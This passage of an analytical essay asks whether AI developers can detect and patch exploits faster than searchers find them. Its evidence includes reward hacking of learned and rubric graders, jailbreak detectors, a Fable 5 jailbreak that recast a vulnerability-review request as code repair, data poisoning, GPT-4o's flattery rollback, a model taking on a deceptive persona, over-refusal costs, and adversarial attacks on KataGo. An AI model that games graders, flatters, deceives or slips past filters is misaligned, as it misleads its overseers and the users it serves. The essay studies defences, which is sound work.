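With the qualities and prices in the simulation, the best product beats the worst by only about 0.05 on the first two terms. The top place in the ranking adds 1.30, and a badge adds 1.20. Affonso took these sizes from published experiments, including ACES, but the simulation can't confirm them. It therefore assumes a buyer that barely responds to quality, and the 37.1% follows from that assumption. When Affonso removed the biases, the extra harm from platform and sellers learning together fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7.

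The simulation suggests that if AI buyers are this biased, ordinary trial and error is enough to exploit them, without anyone understanding the bias or planning anything. The effect on consumers depends heavily on how the platform ranks products. In runs where Affonso fixed the weight that the ranking gave to bids, the sellers' tuning helped consumers at every weight up to two-thirds, but it reduced their surplus by 69% when bids alone decided the order.

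Baumann and colleagues argue that human reviewers differ in their weaknesses, while copies of one AI reviewer share them. Affonso also applies this to shoppers. The argument is plausible, and the shared preference for AI-written text supports it, but the simulation has only one buyer and so doesn't test it.

### Training one model against another

AI developers themselves run the most intense search of this kind when they train a model against a learned grader, which is a model that predicts people's ratings. Gradient descent doesn't have to guess what to change next, as a seller looking at a ranking does, and it can run for as long as the developer pays for it.

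Gao and colleagues measured the result in 2022 with the same set-up as in their selection experiments, in which small graders learn to predict the preferences of a large one. The large grader's rating, which counts as the true one, again rose and then fell, while the small grader's score went on rising. The fitted curve for training is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d again measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model, and α and β depend on the grader. The slope is zero at d* = e^(α/β − 1), where the true rating has risen by βd*. After that the gain shrinks, and it is gone at α = β log d, which is e (about 2.7) times as far out as the peak. Training past that point leaves the model worse than it was at the start.

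Gao and colleagues think that most of the decline is the extremal effect. For example, if longer answers were usually better among the examples the grader learned from, the grader will reward length, and training will lengthen the answers well past the point where it helps. Answering models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at almost the same distance, so the larger one did not go wrong any sooner. But Gao and colleagues considered all their models, which were far less capable than today's, too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

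In the formula of Aouad and colleagues, improving the grader with more comparisons raises the best true rating anyone can reach only as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that rating by only about 40%. They also prove, for an idealized model with bell-curve ratings, that no way of using the comparisons can beat a ceiling of this form. The pattern held when they made the preferences noisy enough to change a third of the labels. Their experiments selected answers from a fixed pool or reweighted the pool to imitate training, and did not include real training runs.

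Many developers now have a language model mark answers against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Noise largely averages out because its direction varies between answers, but bias always pushes the same way, so its effect can build up over training. Known biases include preferences for long answers, flattery and answers that claim to be good.

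*OPD Before RL* (2026) documents what the last of these can do. It searched a model's answers for phrases claiming that the answer was correct or met the criteria, then had another language model regrade the answers it found. The mean score for those answers fell from 0.83 to 0.42, though the drop doesn't apply to everything the model wrote. In one trained model, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of questions, so the rubric score couldn't be used to distinguish better answers from worse ones on those questions.

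An outsider can use the same method. Anyone with an open-weight model to practise on, or enough access to a hosted one, could train a second model to write text that the first scores highly. Researchers have done the equivalent in the game of Go by training programs to beat one particular opponent.

### AI on the defending side

Developers can also run cheap searches, and they can do it before release. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses an adversarial search to improve a grading rubric and repair its defects before any model trains on it. It also describes Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random part of the criteria at every training step so that the model never faces exactly the same rubric twice. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) works on predicting, before training starts, which of a judge's weaknesses a model will discover. That would tell developers which ones to fix first.

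AI systems can also screen inputs. In *OPD Before RL*, the improved judge has to quote the passage that earns each mark, and the quoted lines are then checked. The drop from 0.83 to 0.42 came from the regrading alone, before that check, so a second model with better instructions can catch an answer that fooled the first. Screening has worked less well against sellers. Nimase and colleagues' filter missed most of the rewritten listings, and Wen and colleagues' best defence only reduced the harm. If models tend to favour the same kinds of text, a screener is likely to have some of the same weaknesses as the model it protects.

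Other defences leave the model unchanged and make exploits less profitable. Examples are the $8 stake in Lei and colleagues' market and a ranking that gave some weight to quality in Affonso's market. The stake works only where somebody can later check the claim. It also did little when sellers could talk to one another and had received news of a price war. In that case, there were 8.0 cheating sales with stakes and 9.8 without them.

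For training, Gao and colleagues calculate what developers would gain by periodically replacing the grader with one trained on fresh judgements. If developers use k equally good graders in turn, each over an equal distance, the formula gives a true rating that is higher by βd log k. At the old peak, using four graders would raise the gain from βd* to about 2.4βd*. Gao and colleagues did not test this.

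Defenders can also overestimate how well their own search has worked. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an AI judge that was tuned on 15 software projects until it agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 projects, it agreed with them 51.9% of the time.

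## Can developers observe, patch and retrain fast enough?

A developer whose tests miss an exploit before release can still repair the model afterwards. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two AI researchers who call themselves AI optimists, rest much of their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* on advantages of this kind. They put the risk that AI causes human extinction at about 1%, which the researcher Steven Byrnes thinks far too low in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Extinction is a different subject from exploits in shopping assistants, but the same arguments make the best case against the fourth premise:

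- Developers of a hosted model can record what goes in and what comes out, so an exploit leaves evidence every time somebody uses it.
- They can change the network directly, adjusting its weights until the bad answer becomes unlikely. Nobody can do that to a person's craving for sugar.
- They can test a change on a copy, thousands of times if necessary, before any user meets it.
- One update replaces every hosted copy at once.

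In a reply to Byrnes, Belrose added that developers can return a model to an earlier state, cut its reasoning short or make it explain itself in ordinary language. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher who commented on the same post, is much less optimistic, but he agrees that developers have many advantages over models that they would lack over humans, and that evolution is a misleading comparison for much of the problem.

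*Jailbreaks* are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. The optimists Pope and Belrose argue that they don't show AI to be hard to control, because a jailbreak is itself a way for a person to control an AI. Marks answers that the developer wanted the model never to do certain things, whatever the input, and that a little adversarial pressure is enough to make it do them. His answer fits sellers and authors better, because a shopping assistant that obeys text on the seller's page is under human control, but the customer still loses money.

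### Why selection is slow

Natural selection does respond to exploiters. The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of smaller birds such as reed warblers. Hosts that throw out odd-looking eggs raise more of their own young, so the habit spreads over many generations, and cuckoos whose eggs look more like the hosts' then have more success. Hosts can still be fooled. Reed warblers decide how much food to bring partly from the begging calls in the nest, and a single cuckoo chick calls so fast that it sounds like a whole brood.

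Cuckoos and their hosts both change by selection, so neither can get very far ahead. Food companies can change their products without waiting for anyone to reproduce. The usual formula for selection on a trait, such as a taste for sugar, is R = h²S, where R is the change in one generation, h² is the share of the variation that children inherit, and S is the difference between the parents' average, weighted by their number of children, and the population's average.

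Suppose people with a weaker sweet tooth have slightly more children, so that the selection differential S is 0.1 standard deviations, and heritability h² is 0.3. The taste for sugar then weakens by 0.03 standard deviations per generation, so a shift of one standard deviation takes about 33 generations, or 900 years. A company can develop a new drink in months. Even this slow rate assumes that eating sugar reduces how many children people have, and much of the harm from a bad diet comes after they have had them.

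People could not keep up with food chemistry mainly because they responded too slowly. AI developers respond in days or weeks, but searchers are also much faster now, so whether developers can keep up depends on how the two speeds compare.

### How many exploits are live at once?

Little's law, a theorem about queues, relates the two speeds. It holds that

L = λW

where λ is the average rate at which things arrive, W is the average time each one stays, and L is the average number present. For exploits, λ is the rate at which searchers find them and W is the average time from discovery to a working patch. If searchers find 20 exploits a month and each lasts half a month, 10 are live at any time. The law requires no assumption about how the arrivals are spaced. It does require that the averages settle down, which they won't if developers patch more slowly than searchers find.

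Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells a guardrail, a small model that screens what goes into and comes out of a larger one. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sangfor's staff could handle three or four new threats a month by hand, at 40 to 90 hours each. In two months between April and June 2026, 15 threats needed a patch, or 7.5 a month. If staff had handled them all by hand, the backlog would have grown by about four threats a month.

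Ming and colleagues automated most of the work. Staff confirm a threat and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. AI systems then write about 4,000 training examples, check them, retrain the guardrail and test it. A patch takes 16 to 24 hours, and in those two months the system closed 14 of the 15 threats by itself. If 7.5 threats appeared each month and each took a day to close, an average of 0.25 would be open at any time.

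However, the one day for patching starts when staff confirm the threat, while W starts when the first searcher finds it. If staff usually took three weeks to notice a threat, W would be 22 days and an average of 5.5 threats would be live at once. Going back to 90-hour manual repairs would raise that only to about 6.2, if the staff could keep up. Once patching takes a day, nearly all the remaining delay is the time staff take to notice the threat.

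Little's law gives the number of open exploits but not the harm they do, which also depends on how fast they spread. Suppose 10 people use an exploit on its first day and daily use doubles every two days. It will have been used about 250 times after one week and about 3,100 times after two. Halving W from two weeks to one would therefore prevent more than 90% of the uses, though it would only halve the number of open exploits.

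### Who notices?

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how well a jailbreak detector works over time without updates. They collected 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023, and trained the detector on only the first month. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Weekly retraining cut the share of jailbreaks the detector missed from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. This required no new human labels, because the detector labelled each week's requests itself and then trained on those labels. Jailbreaks changed slowly, so it could usually recognize a new one by its resemblance to an old one. The method fails on a completely new attack, since the detector labels the attack harmless and then trains on that mistake. Piet and colleagues also assume that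 attackers either don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. Their data therefore show how well developers can keep up with gradual change, but are weaker evidence about attackers who react to each patch.

To catch new attacks, Piet and colleagues added a monitor that looks at results. It separates the jailbreak from the harmful question, tries the jailbreak on other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether the model answers them. The monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks and raised more false alarms, but it caught some attacks that the retrained detector had missed. This works because everybody agrees that a jailbreak has succeeded when the model gives an answer it should have refused to give. A product page that exploits an assistant produces only a product recommendation, like the thousands the assistant makes every day, so somebody would have to know that the product was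 a poor choice to find the exploit.

Looking for unusual inputs doesn't solve this. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that existing filters stopped as few as 12% of jailbreaks of types they had not trained on. It proposes a guardrail that treats off-distribution inputs as possible attacks and retrains on them, which reached full protection after a median of two updates. But when Ming and colleagues tested it on Sangfor's threats, it never flagged two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary prose as off-distribution. Its F1 scores on them, which account for both misses and false alarms, were 18.8 and 70.1 out of 100. Sangfor's guardrail scored about 99 on both after staff had pointed them out.

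Sangfor mostly learns of such gaps from its customers. A bank, for example, might report that requests for help with gambling are getting through. Its system also searches the traffic by measuring how far the meaning of each conversation lies from the ten most similar training examples. It keeps conversations more unusual than 99% of the training data and groups them by topic. Staff look at a group once it has at least 30 conversations, so they may never see an exploit that a few people use quietly.

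Many of the exploits in earlier sections would go unnoticed for similar reasons. A listing in a neutral tone or a paper with a confident introduction looks legitimate, and a user who enjoys flattery has no reason to complain. Hidden instructions, by contrast, are easy to recognize once somebody looks, and some of the memory tricks Microsoft found had stopped working on its own assistant by the time it reported them.

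A small share of exploits can come to outnumber the rest if developers never notice them. Suppose searchers find 20 exploits a month, and developers patch 18 of them in half a month but never notice the other two. On average, nine of the noticed exploits are live at any time. The unnoticed ones accumulate to 24 after a year, and faster patching doesn't reduce that number.

### Does a patch cover the variants?

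If a patch stops only the exact input that somebody reported, a searcher can change a few words and carry on. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether one example is enough to block a whole family of attacks. They took six known kinds of jailbreak and proceeded as follows:

1. The defender sees one successful example of each kind.
2. A language model writes about 1,000 imitations of each, aimed at many different harmful requests.
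3. The defender retrains a small filter on the imitations, together with harmless requests.
4. The defender sets the filter's threshold so that it refuses no more requests than before.

New attacks of the same six kinds then succeeded 99.6% less often on average, and altered versions that the filter had never seen succeeded 93.6% less often. Without the imitations, 12% of all the attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with them. Filters made of text-matching rules worked well on the original kinds but much worse on the altered ones.

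These results are impressive for a single example, but Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance, whereas a real searcher can test inputs on the patched filter and see which get through. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the patching works may design attacks around it, and that people had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of their release. Even a fifteenfold drop means only that a searcher needs about 15 times as many attempts, if the attempts are independent. That is a serious obstacle for a person typing by hand but a minor one for a program, unless the developer notices the failed attempts and closes the account.

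Ming and colleagues tested Sangfor's deployed guardrail on reproductions of three published attacks. The guardrail had never trained on published attacks, but each of the three was related to a threat that it had learned from customers' traffic. It scored 92 to 97 on F1, up from 71 to 82 before any patches. Later patches did not undo earlier ones, because each new version starts again from the same base model and trains on all the examples kept so far. The system failed to close only one threat, an attack in a language with little written text. The AI systems that write its training examples are weak in such languages, which suggests that automatic patching covers only the exploits that the defender's own models can imitate.

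A better filter can also lower λ, the rate at which searchers find new exploits. Anthropic pays outside testers to attack the filters meant to keep its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers found 13 serious holes in the older filters in 695,000 attempts. They found two in 226,000 attempts against a new filter that reads each answer together with the question, about half the earlier rate. Four of the 13 holes in the older filters worked on all eight test questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. With the new filter, testers found only one hole that worked on all eight, after 100 hours.

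Testers found serious holes in a cheaper two-stage version at about the same rate, and none of these drew out nearly complete answers to every question. Expert testers outside the paid programme then found some that did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The final system, which combines several such filters, withstood more than 1,700 hours of testing without a failure of that kind. This is progress on λ, but the outside experts' success is a reason not to treat the paid testers' record as a measure of what determined searchers can do. The longest public record of repair and renewed attack is for programs that play the board game Go.

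### Copies out of reach and harm that stays

A patch helps only if it reaches the model people are using, and with an open-weight model that depends on each owner. If each owner has a 5% chance of updating in any given month, the average copy is 20 months out of date. With 20 new exploits a month, that copy is vulnerable to 400, compared with 10 for a hosted model whose developer patches in half a month.

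The difference is smaller when an attack harms the model's owner. A shop that runs an open-weight assistant loses customers if sellers manipulate it, so it has a motive to update. It can also put a filter in front of the model, as Peng and colleagues did with two open-weight models. An owner who wants harmful answers can leave out the filter and retrain the model to stop refusing. Against such an owner, the developer can rely only on measures it took before release.

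Some harm is also irreversible. A customer can return headphones and a conference can withdraw its acceptance of a paper, but nobody can take back weapon instructions that someone has read. Peng and colleagues think their approach suits failures that each do little damage, because developers then have time to respond, and that it may be inadequate where one bad answer can cause substantial harm.

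If developers cannot patch fast enough, they have to block requests in advance and accept many mistakes. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that the model could significantly help somebody trying to make a biological weapon (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic has also drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. Raters may raise a jailbreak's score if it exploits a fundamental ability of the model and will take a long time to patch. The company evidently expects some exploits of this kind.

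### The withdrawal of June 2026

Fable 5 also became the first AI model that a government took off the market because of an exploit. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, along with Claude Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model. Fable has strict filters for general use, while Mythos has fewer filters and went only to selected organizations for defensive security work.

On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls this unprecedented, partly because the department had long held that using software remotely is not an export. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees too. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.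 The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and a script run by the programmer Simon Willison lost access to Fable at 9:59 that evening. A developer can evidently stop an exploit of a hosted model within hours by switching the model off for all users.

It is fairly clear that a reported jailbreak prompted the order, though the jailbreak's seriousness is disputed. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the letter contained no specific details and that the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how an attacker could use one.

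Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report unpaid at Anthropic's request, described the method in an article that Willison quotes. Fable refused to review code for security problems but agreed to repair the same code, and the researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. The exploit reworded the request but left much of the work the same.

Mayer Brown cites press reports that a US company had warned officials about access to the model's unrestricted abilities, such as finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing attack code. Anthropic replies that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Moussouris reached a similar one and called the requests ordinary defensive work.

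Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government let selected US organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. The controls lasted 18 days, but that time included negotiations as well as retraining, so it doesn't measure how long the patch took. It does show that a patch may have to satisfy people besides its developer. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

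The affair also shows a kind of exploit that a patch can't cleanly remove. To repair a security flaw, a model has to find it, and to test the repair, it has to identify how an attacker would use the flaw. Moussouris argues that removing this ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic concedes that the new filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

### What false refusals cost

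A developer could block almost every exploit by refusing almost every request, so a patch succeeds only if honest users can still get their work done. The figures for narrow filters are encouraging. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first filters of this type raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or 19 extra refusals, and required 23.7% more computation. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of traffic and used less than a fortieth of the computation of their first filter that read questions and answers together.

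Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. The first test takes very little compute because it uses numbers the model already computes as it writes. Its false alarms are acceptable because an alarm only sends the exchange to a stronger filter, which makes the decision.

At this scale, even a 0.05% flag rate stops many innocent people. The system would flag 500 of every million exchanges, compared with 3,800 at the older rate. If one exchange in a million were a real attempt to get help with a weapon, at least 499 of those 500 flags would be mistakes. That many mistakes seems acceptable if the filter stops a biological weapon, but excessive if it stops an over-polished product page.

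Broader filters block many more harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many probably harmless requests, a zone it calls the safety margin. When a filter triggers, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* gives Anthropic's estimate that this happens in under 5% of sessions. Since a session can contain many exchanges, this figure is not directly comparable with 0.05%.

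The average also hides large differences between subjects, so a chemist and a novelist would have had very different opinions of the model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which was the second-best result. When the testers counted refusals as failures, its score fell to 55.56% and its rank to 94th.

Developers can patch false refusals too. In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, after consulting experts and rewriting the rules that its biology filter learns from. The change came about two months after the release, and questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

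A patch can reduce false alarms without letting more attacks through. In March 2026, Sangfor's guardrail caught 97.4% of the harmful requests in a test of role-playing prompts, but it also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. After Ming and colleagues patched the guardrail, it caught 97.7% of the harmful requests and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones. They had trained it on harmless and harmful requests in the same style, so it could not rely on style to tell them apart. For subjects such as gambling, they paired each harmful request with a legitimate one on the same topic.

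This method fails when a harmless request and a harmful one are identical. If a security professional and a criminal ask for the same thing, no filter can tell them apart from the text. Anthropic addresses this by giving verified users more access, which shifts the difficulty from classifying requests to verifying users.

Noticing exploits also has a downside. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 customer data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and it admits that this has hurt its relations with customers. The first advantage optimists cite, that developers can see everything, depends on users' willingness to let them.

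### When the retraining itself goes wrong

Retraining works only as well as the signal used to guide it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas and encouraging risky decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions within two days, and on April 28 it began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day. On speed alone, the episode supports the view that developers can respond fast enough, because OpenAI removed the fault in less than a week from a product that hundreds of millions of people used weekly.

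The cause is less reassuring. OpenAI wrote afterwards that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked useful by itself, but together they weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. Nobody had attacked the model. Users rated answers as they pleased and training reinforced whatever they liked, so the developer's own update process became a search that found the cues that trigger human approval, much as Cadbury Schweppes's tastings had.

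The checks before release failed for the same reason. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model anyway. People noticed the problem because the flattery was so extreme that it became a public joke. Milder flattery would have earned approval without the ridicule, and could have stayed. In 2023, Marks had raised a more serious version of this worry, that training a model on what looks good to its evaluators could teach it to deceive them systematically, for example by adding errors too subtle for them to catch.

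Outsiders can also influence a model through its training text, much of which developers collect from the public web, where anybody can publish. Published text has also changed a model's behaviour by accident. Willison quotes Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, which describes an early version of the model that sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI. The character came from transcripts that Anthropic's own researchers had published, and which had probably ended up in the training data. Anthropic removed most of the behaviour by retraining the model on the same situations, using answers from an older model that had never seen the transcripts. The company now adds a marker to transcripts it publishes, so that developers can leave them out of future training.

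Someone could deliberately plant text in a model's training data to create a fault. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to make a language model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. The number hardly depended on the size of the model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Anyone could publish 250 web pages, but an attacker would also have to get them past the developer's selection of training text. The experiment used a harmless fault and models of up to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

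Text planted in training data shifts the advantage in speed from the developer to the attacker. The attacker writes it months before the model exists, and nothing unusual appears in the traffic until somebody uses the trigger. Removing its effect may require retraining, and restoring an earlier version helps only if that version was not trained on the text.

Automatic patching can also be poisoned, because it learns from what users send. An attacker could flood a guardrail with odd but harmless requests until it learned to block them, or feed it mislabelled examples of a real attack. The detector that Piet and colleagues retrained on its own labels has no human reviewer to stop this. Ming and colleagues considered removing the last human step from Sangfor's system but kept it because it makes the process hard to poison. At two hours per threat and 7.5 threats a month, that step takes about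 15 hours of staff time a month.

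## What happened when a Go program was patched again and again?

Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly found ways to beat KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go, and its developer has repeatedly patched it. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player removes a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

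KataGo's neural network learned Go by playing against itself. Given a position, it suggests next moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo looks ahead by repeatedly following a promising line of play to a new position, having the network assess that position, and using the result to choose which line to follow next. Each repetition is called a *visit*. With only 64 visits per move, the December 2023 version had a higher estimated rating than any human player in history.

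### The attack of 2022

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones whenever it won often enough.

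The first exploit won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. The adversary got KataGo to pass while behind on points, which ended the game. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

Researchers ran the search again on the patched KataGo and found a deeper weakness. The new adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the adversary captures the whole ring. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. The search took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics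 processor), about a tenth of what KataGo's training had taken by then.

The adversary loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo only because KataGo misjudges rings, and a person can exploit that too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By comparison, when Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, played KataGo in 2026, he received two stones and extra thinking time to make the chances roughly equal, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

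Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before a deliberate search found it three years later.

### Training on known bad positions

David Wu, KataGo's developer, responded in December 2022 with *adversarial training*, retraining a system on the inputs that defeated it. At first, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games started from hand-written positions in which the ring attack was already under way. This share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other rings that KataGo misjudged. The patch stopped the original adversary, which lost all 50 test games against the May 2023 version even though KataGo used only 32 visits per move.

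Wang and colleagues then resumed training the adversary, this time against patched versions of the program. After another 1,155 GPU-days, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found two ways to beat the December 2023 version, which had been through a full year of this training. One was another variant of the ring, which won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The other, the "gift attack", doesn't use a ring and won 91% of games at 512 visits. In this attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. It would normally capture one stone in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that, and a group that the adversary had nearly lost survives. In a sample game on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo rated its chance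 of winning at 98% by move 24 and made the first damaging gift at move 344.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to the training. Against the May 2024 version, the gift attack's win rate fell from 91% to 0%, and the ring variant's from 65% to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues resumed training an older adversary, and after only 293 GPU-days it had learned to make a larger ring, with which it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

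The paper reports that the original adversary never beat the patched program, but that further training brought its win rate back up to 92% for 8% of the compute used on the defence. That 8% appears to compare the attackers' extra training with all of KataGo's training after December 2022. Well under 1% of KataGo's practice games in that period started from a bad position, so most of the compute counted as defence went to ordinary training that would have happened anyway.

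### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu had kept the patches small to protect KataGo's ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues wanted to know what a more determined defender could do, so they took the June 2022 version and simulated an arms race:

1. Retrain KataGo, with 18% of its games against the newest adversary and the rest against itself, until it stops improving against that adversary.
2. Retrain the adversary against the new KataGo, until it wins most games or uses up its compute budget.
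3. Repeat, for nine rounds in all.

In each round KataGo quickly learned to beat the newest adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and it kept beating the older ones. It rarely reached 100%, although the adversaries played weak Go.

The researchers then tested the final program in two ways. They trained the adversary for a ninth round without retraining KataGo in response, and the adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. They also trained a new adversary outside the arms race, starting from an early version of the 2022 adversary that had not yet learned to use rings. The new adversary developed its own ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the compute that had gone into the program it beat.

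That compute includes KataGo's original training, which makes the attack's compute look smaller by comparison. The arms race alone used about 6,600 GPU-days, counting both sides and the 2022 adversary it began with. The fresh adversary used 1,401, roughly a fifth as much.

A second new adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits. It had the odd habit of passing on its first few moves, and *Iterated adversarial training* notes that changing one of KataGo's default settings would defeat it. The researchers think they would probably have found a different adversary if they had trained against the changed setting.

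The table shows how the best new ring attack did against each version. "Prior patching" is the adversarial training that the version had already received.

| KataGo version | Prior patching | Losses at 4,096 visits | Losses with deeper look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 18% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
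| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| June 2022, retrained | 8 adversaries after the original | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |

Patching clearly helped at first, but the numbers don't fall steadily after that. They measure progress imperfectly, because the attackers used different amounts of training each time and luck played a large part. The attack on the May 2024 version took about a quarter as much extra training as the one on the December 2023 version. Tseng and colleagues suspect this was because the earlier adversary had a slow training schedule and got stuck on a ring that was hard to improve, not because the newer program was easier to exploit.

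### A different network design

KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information mainly from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe that fails on large groups. Programs with similar networks, such as Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, had the same weakness.

Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program built on a transformer, the design behind most language models, in which any part of the input can directly influence any other. The program reached about the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never played this program, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

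The researchers also built a position by hand on a small 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate for White correctly dropped to 1.7%. So the convolutional design can't be the main cause. The transformer had only 16 layers, though, and Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper one would do better.

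### What the patches bought

Patching more or less stopped every attack that went into the training, and the repairs lasted. New attacks also became harder to find in some respects. Wang and colleagues needed more compute for each point of win rate against the patched program than against the original. Tseng and colleagues noticed that their adversary for the December 2023 version made nearly the same ring every time, which suggests that fewer kinds of ring still worked.

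Deep look-ahead also helped a lot. The two new adversaries that won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits won only 4% and 5% at 4,096, and further training hardly improved them. But the ninth-round adversary won 42% at 65,536 visits, so some effective attacks remained, and it is hard to know in advance whether a given search for attacks will find one.

The patches weakened KataGo's ordinary play only slightly. After the arms race, it was 107 rating points weaker than the original and lost 66% of their games at 4,096 visits, but it was still far stronger than any human.

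Whether attack or defence takes less compute depends on whether the search for attacks counts as part of defence. Over the nine rounds, retraining KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Fixing a known attack therefore takes far less compute than finding one. But a defender can't train on an attack that nobody has found, so it has to search as well, and it has to find all the attacks that matter while an attacker needs only one. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers. They add that a way to generate varied attacks with less compute might change this, since KataGo could then train on many more of them.

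### Why didn't KataGo learn the general lesson?

A human amateur can defend against all of the ring attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring is captured. Tseng and colleagues say the variants look only subtly different to a person. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained on, but this didn't carry over smoothly to rings of a different size or with a different group inside. They attribute this to each patch covering a set of instances rather than the concept.

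In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives an example of how the mistake might arise. An *eye* is an empty point that a group encloses, and a group with two real eyes is safe. An eye is usually false if the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonal to it. This rule fails for a group that loops back on itself, which may survive with two eyes that both look false. Loops are rare in ordinary games, so the network extrapolates from ordinary groups and gets them wrong. In the terms used for other AI systems, the group's safety is the target and the local pattern is a learned proxy. Wu also says that nobody is entirely sure why networks make this kind of mistake.

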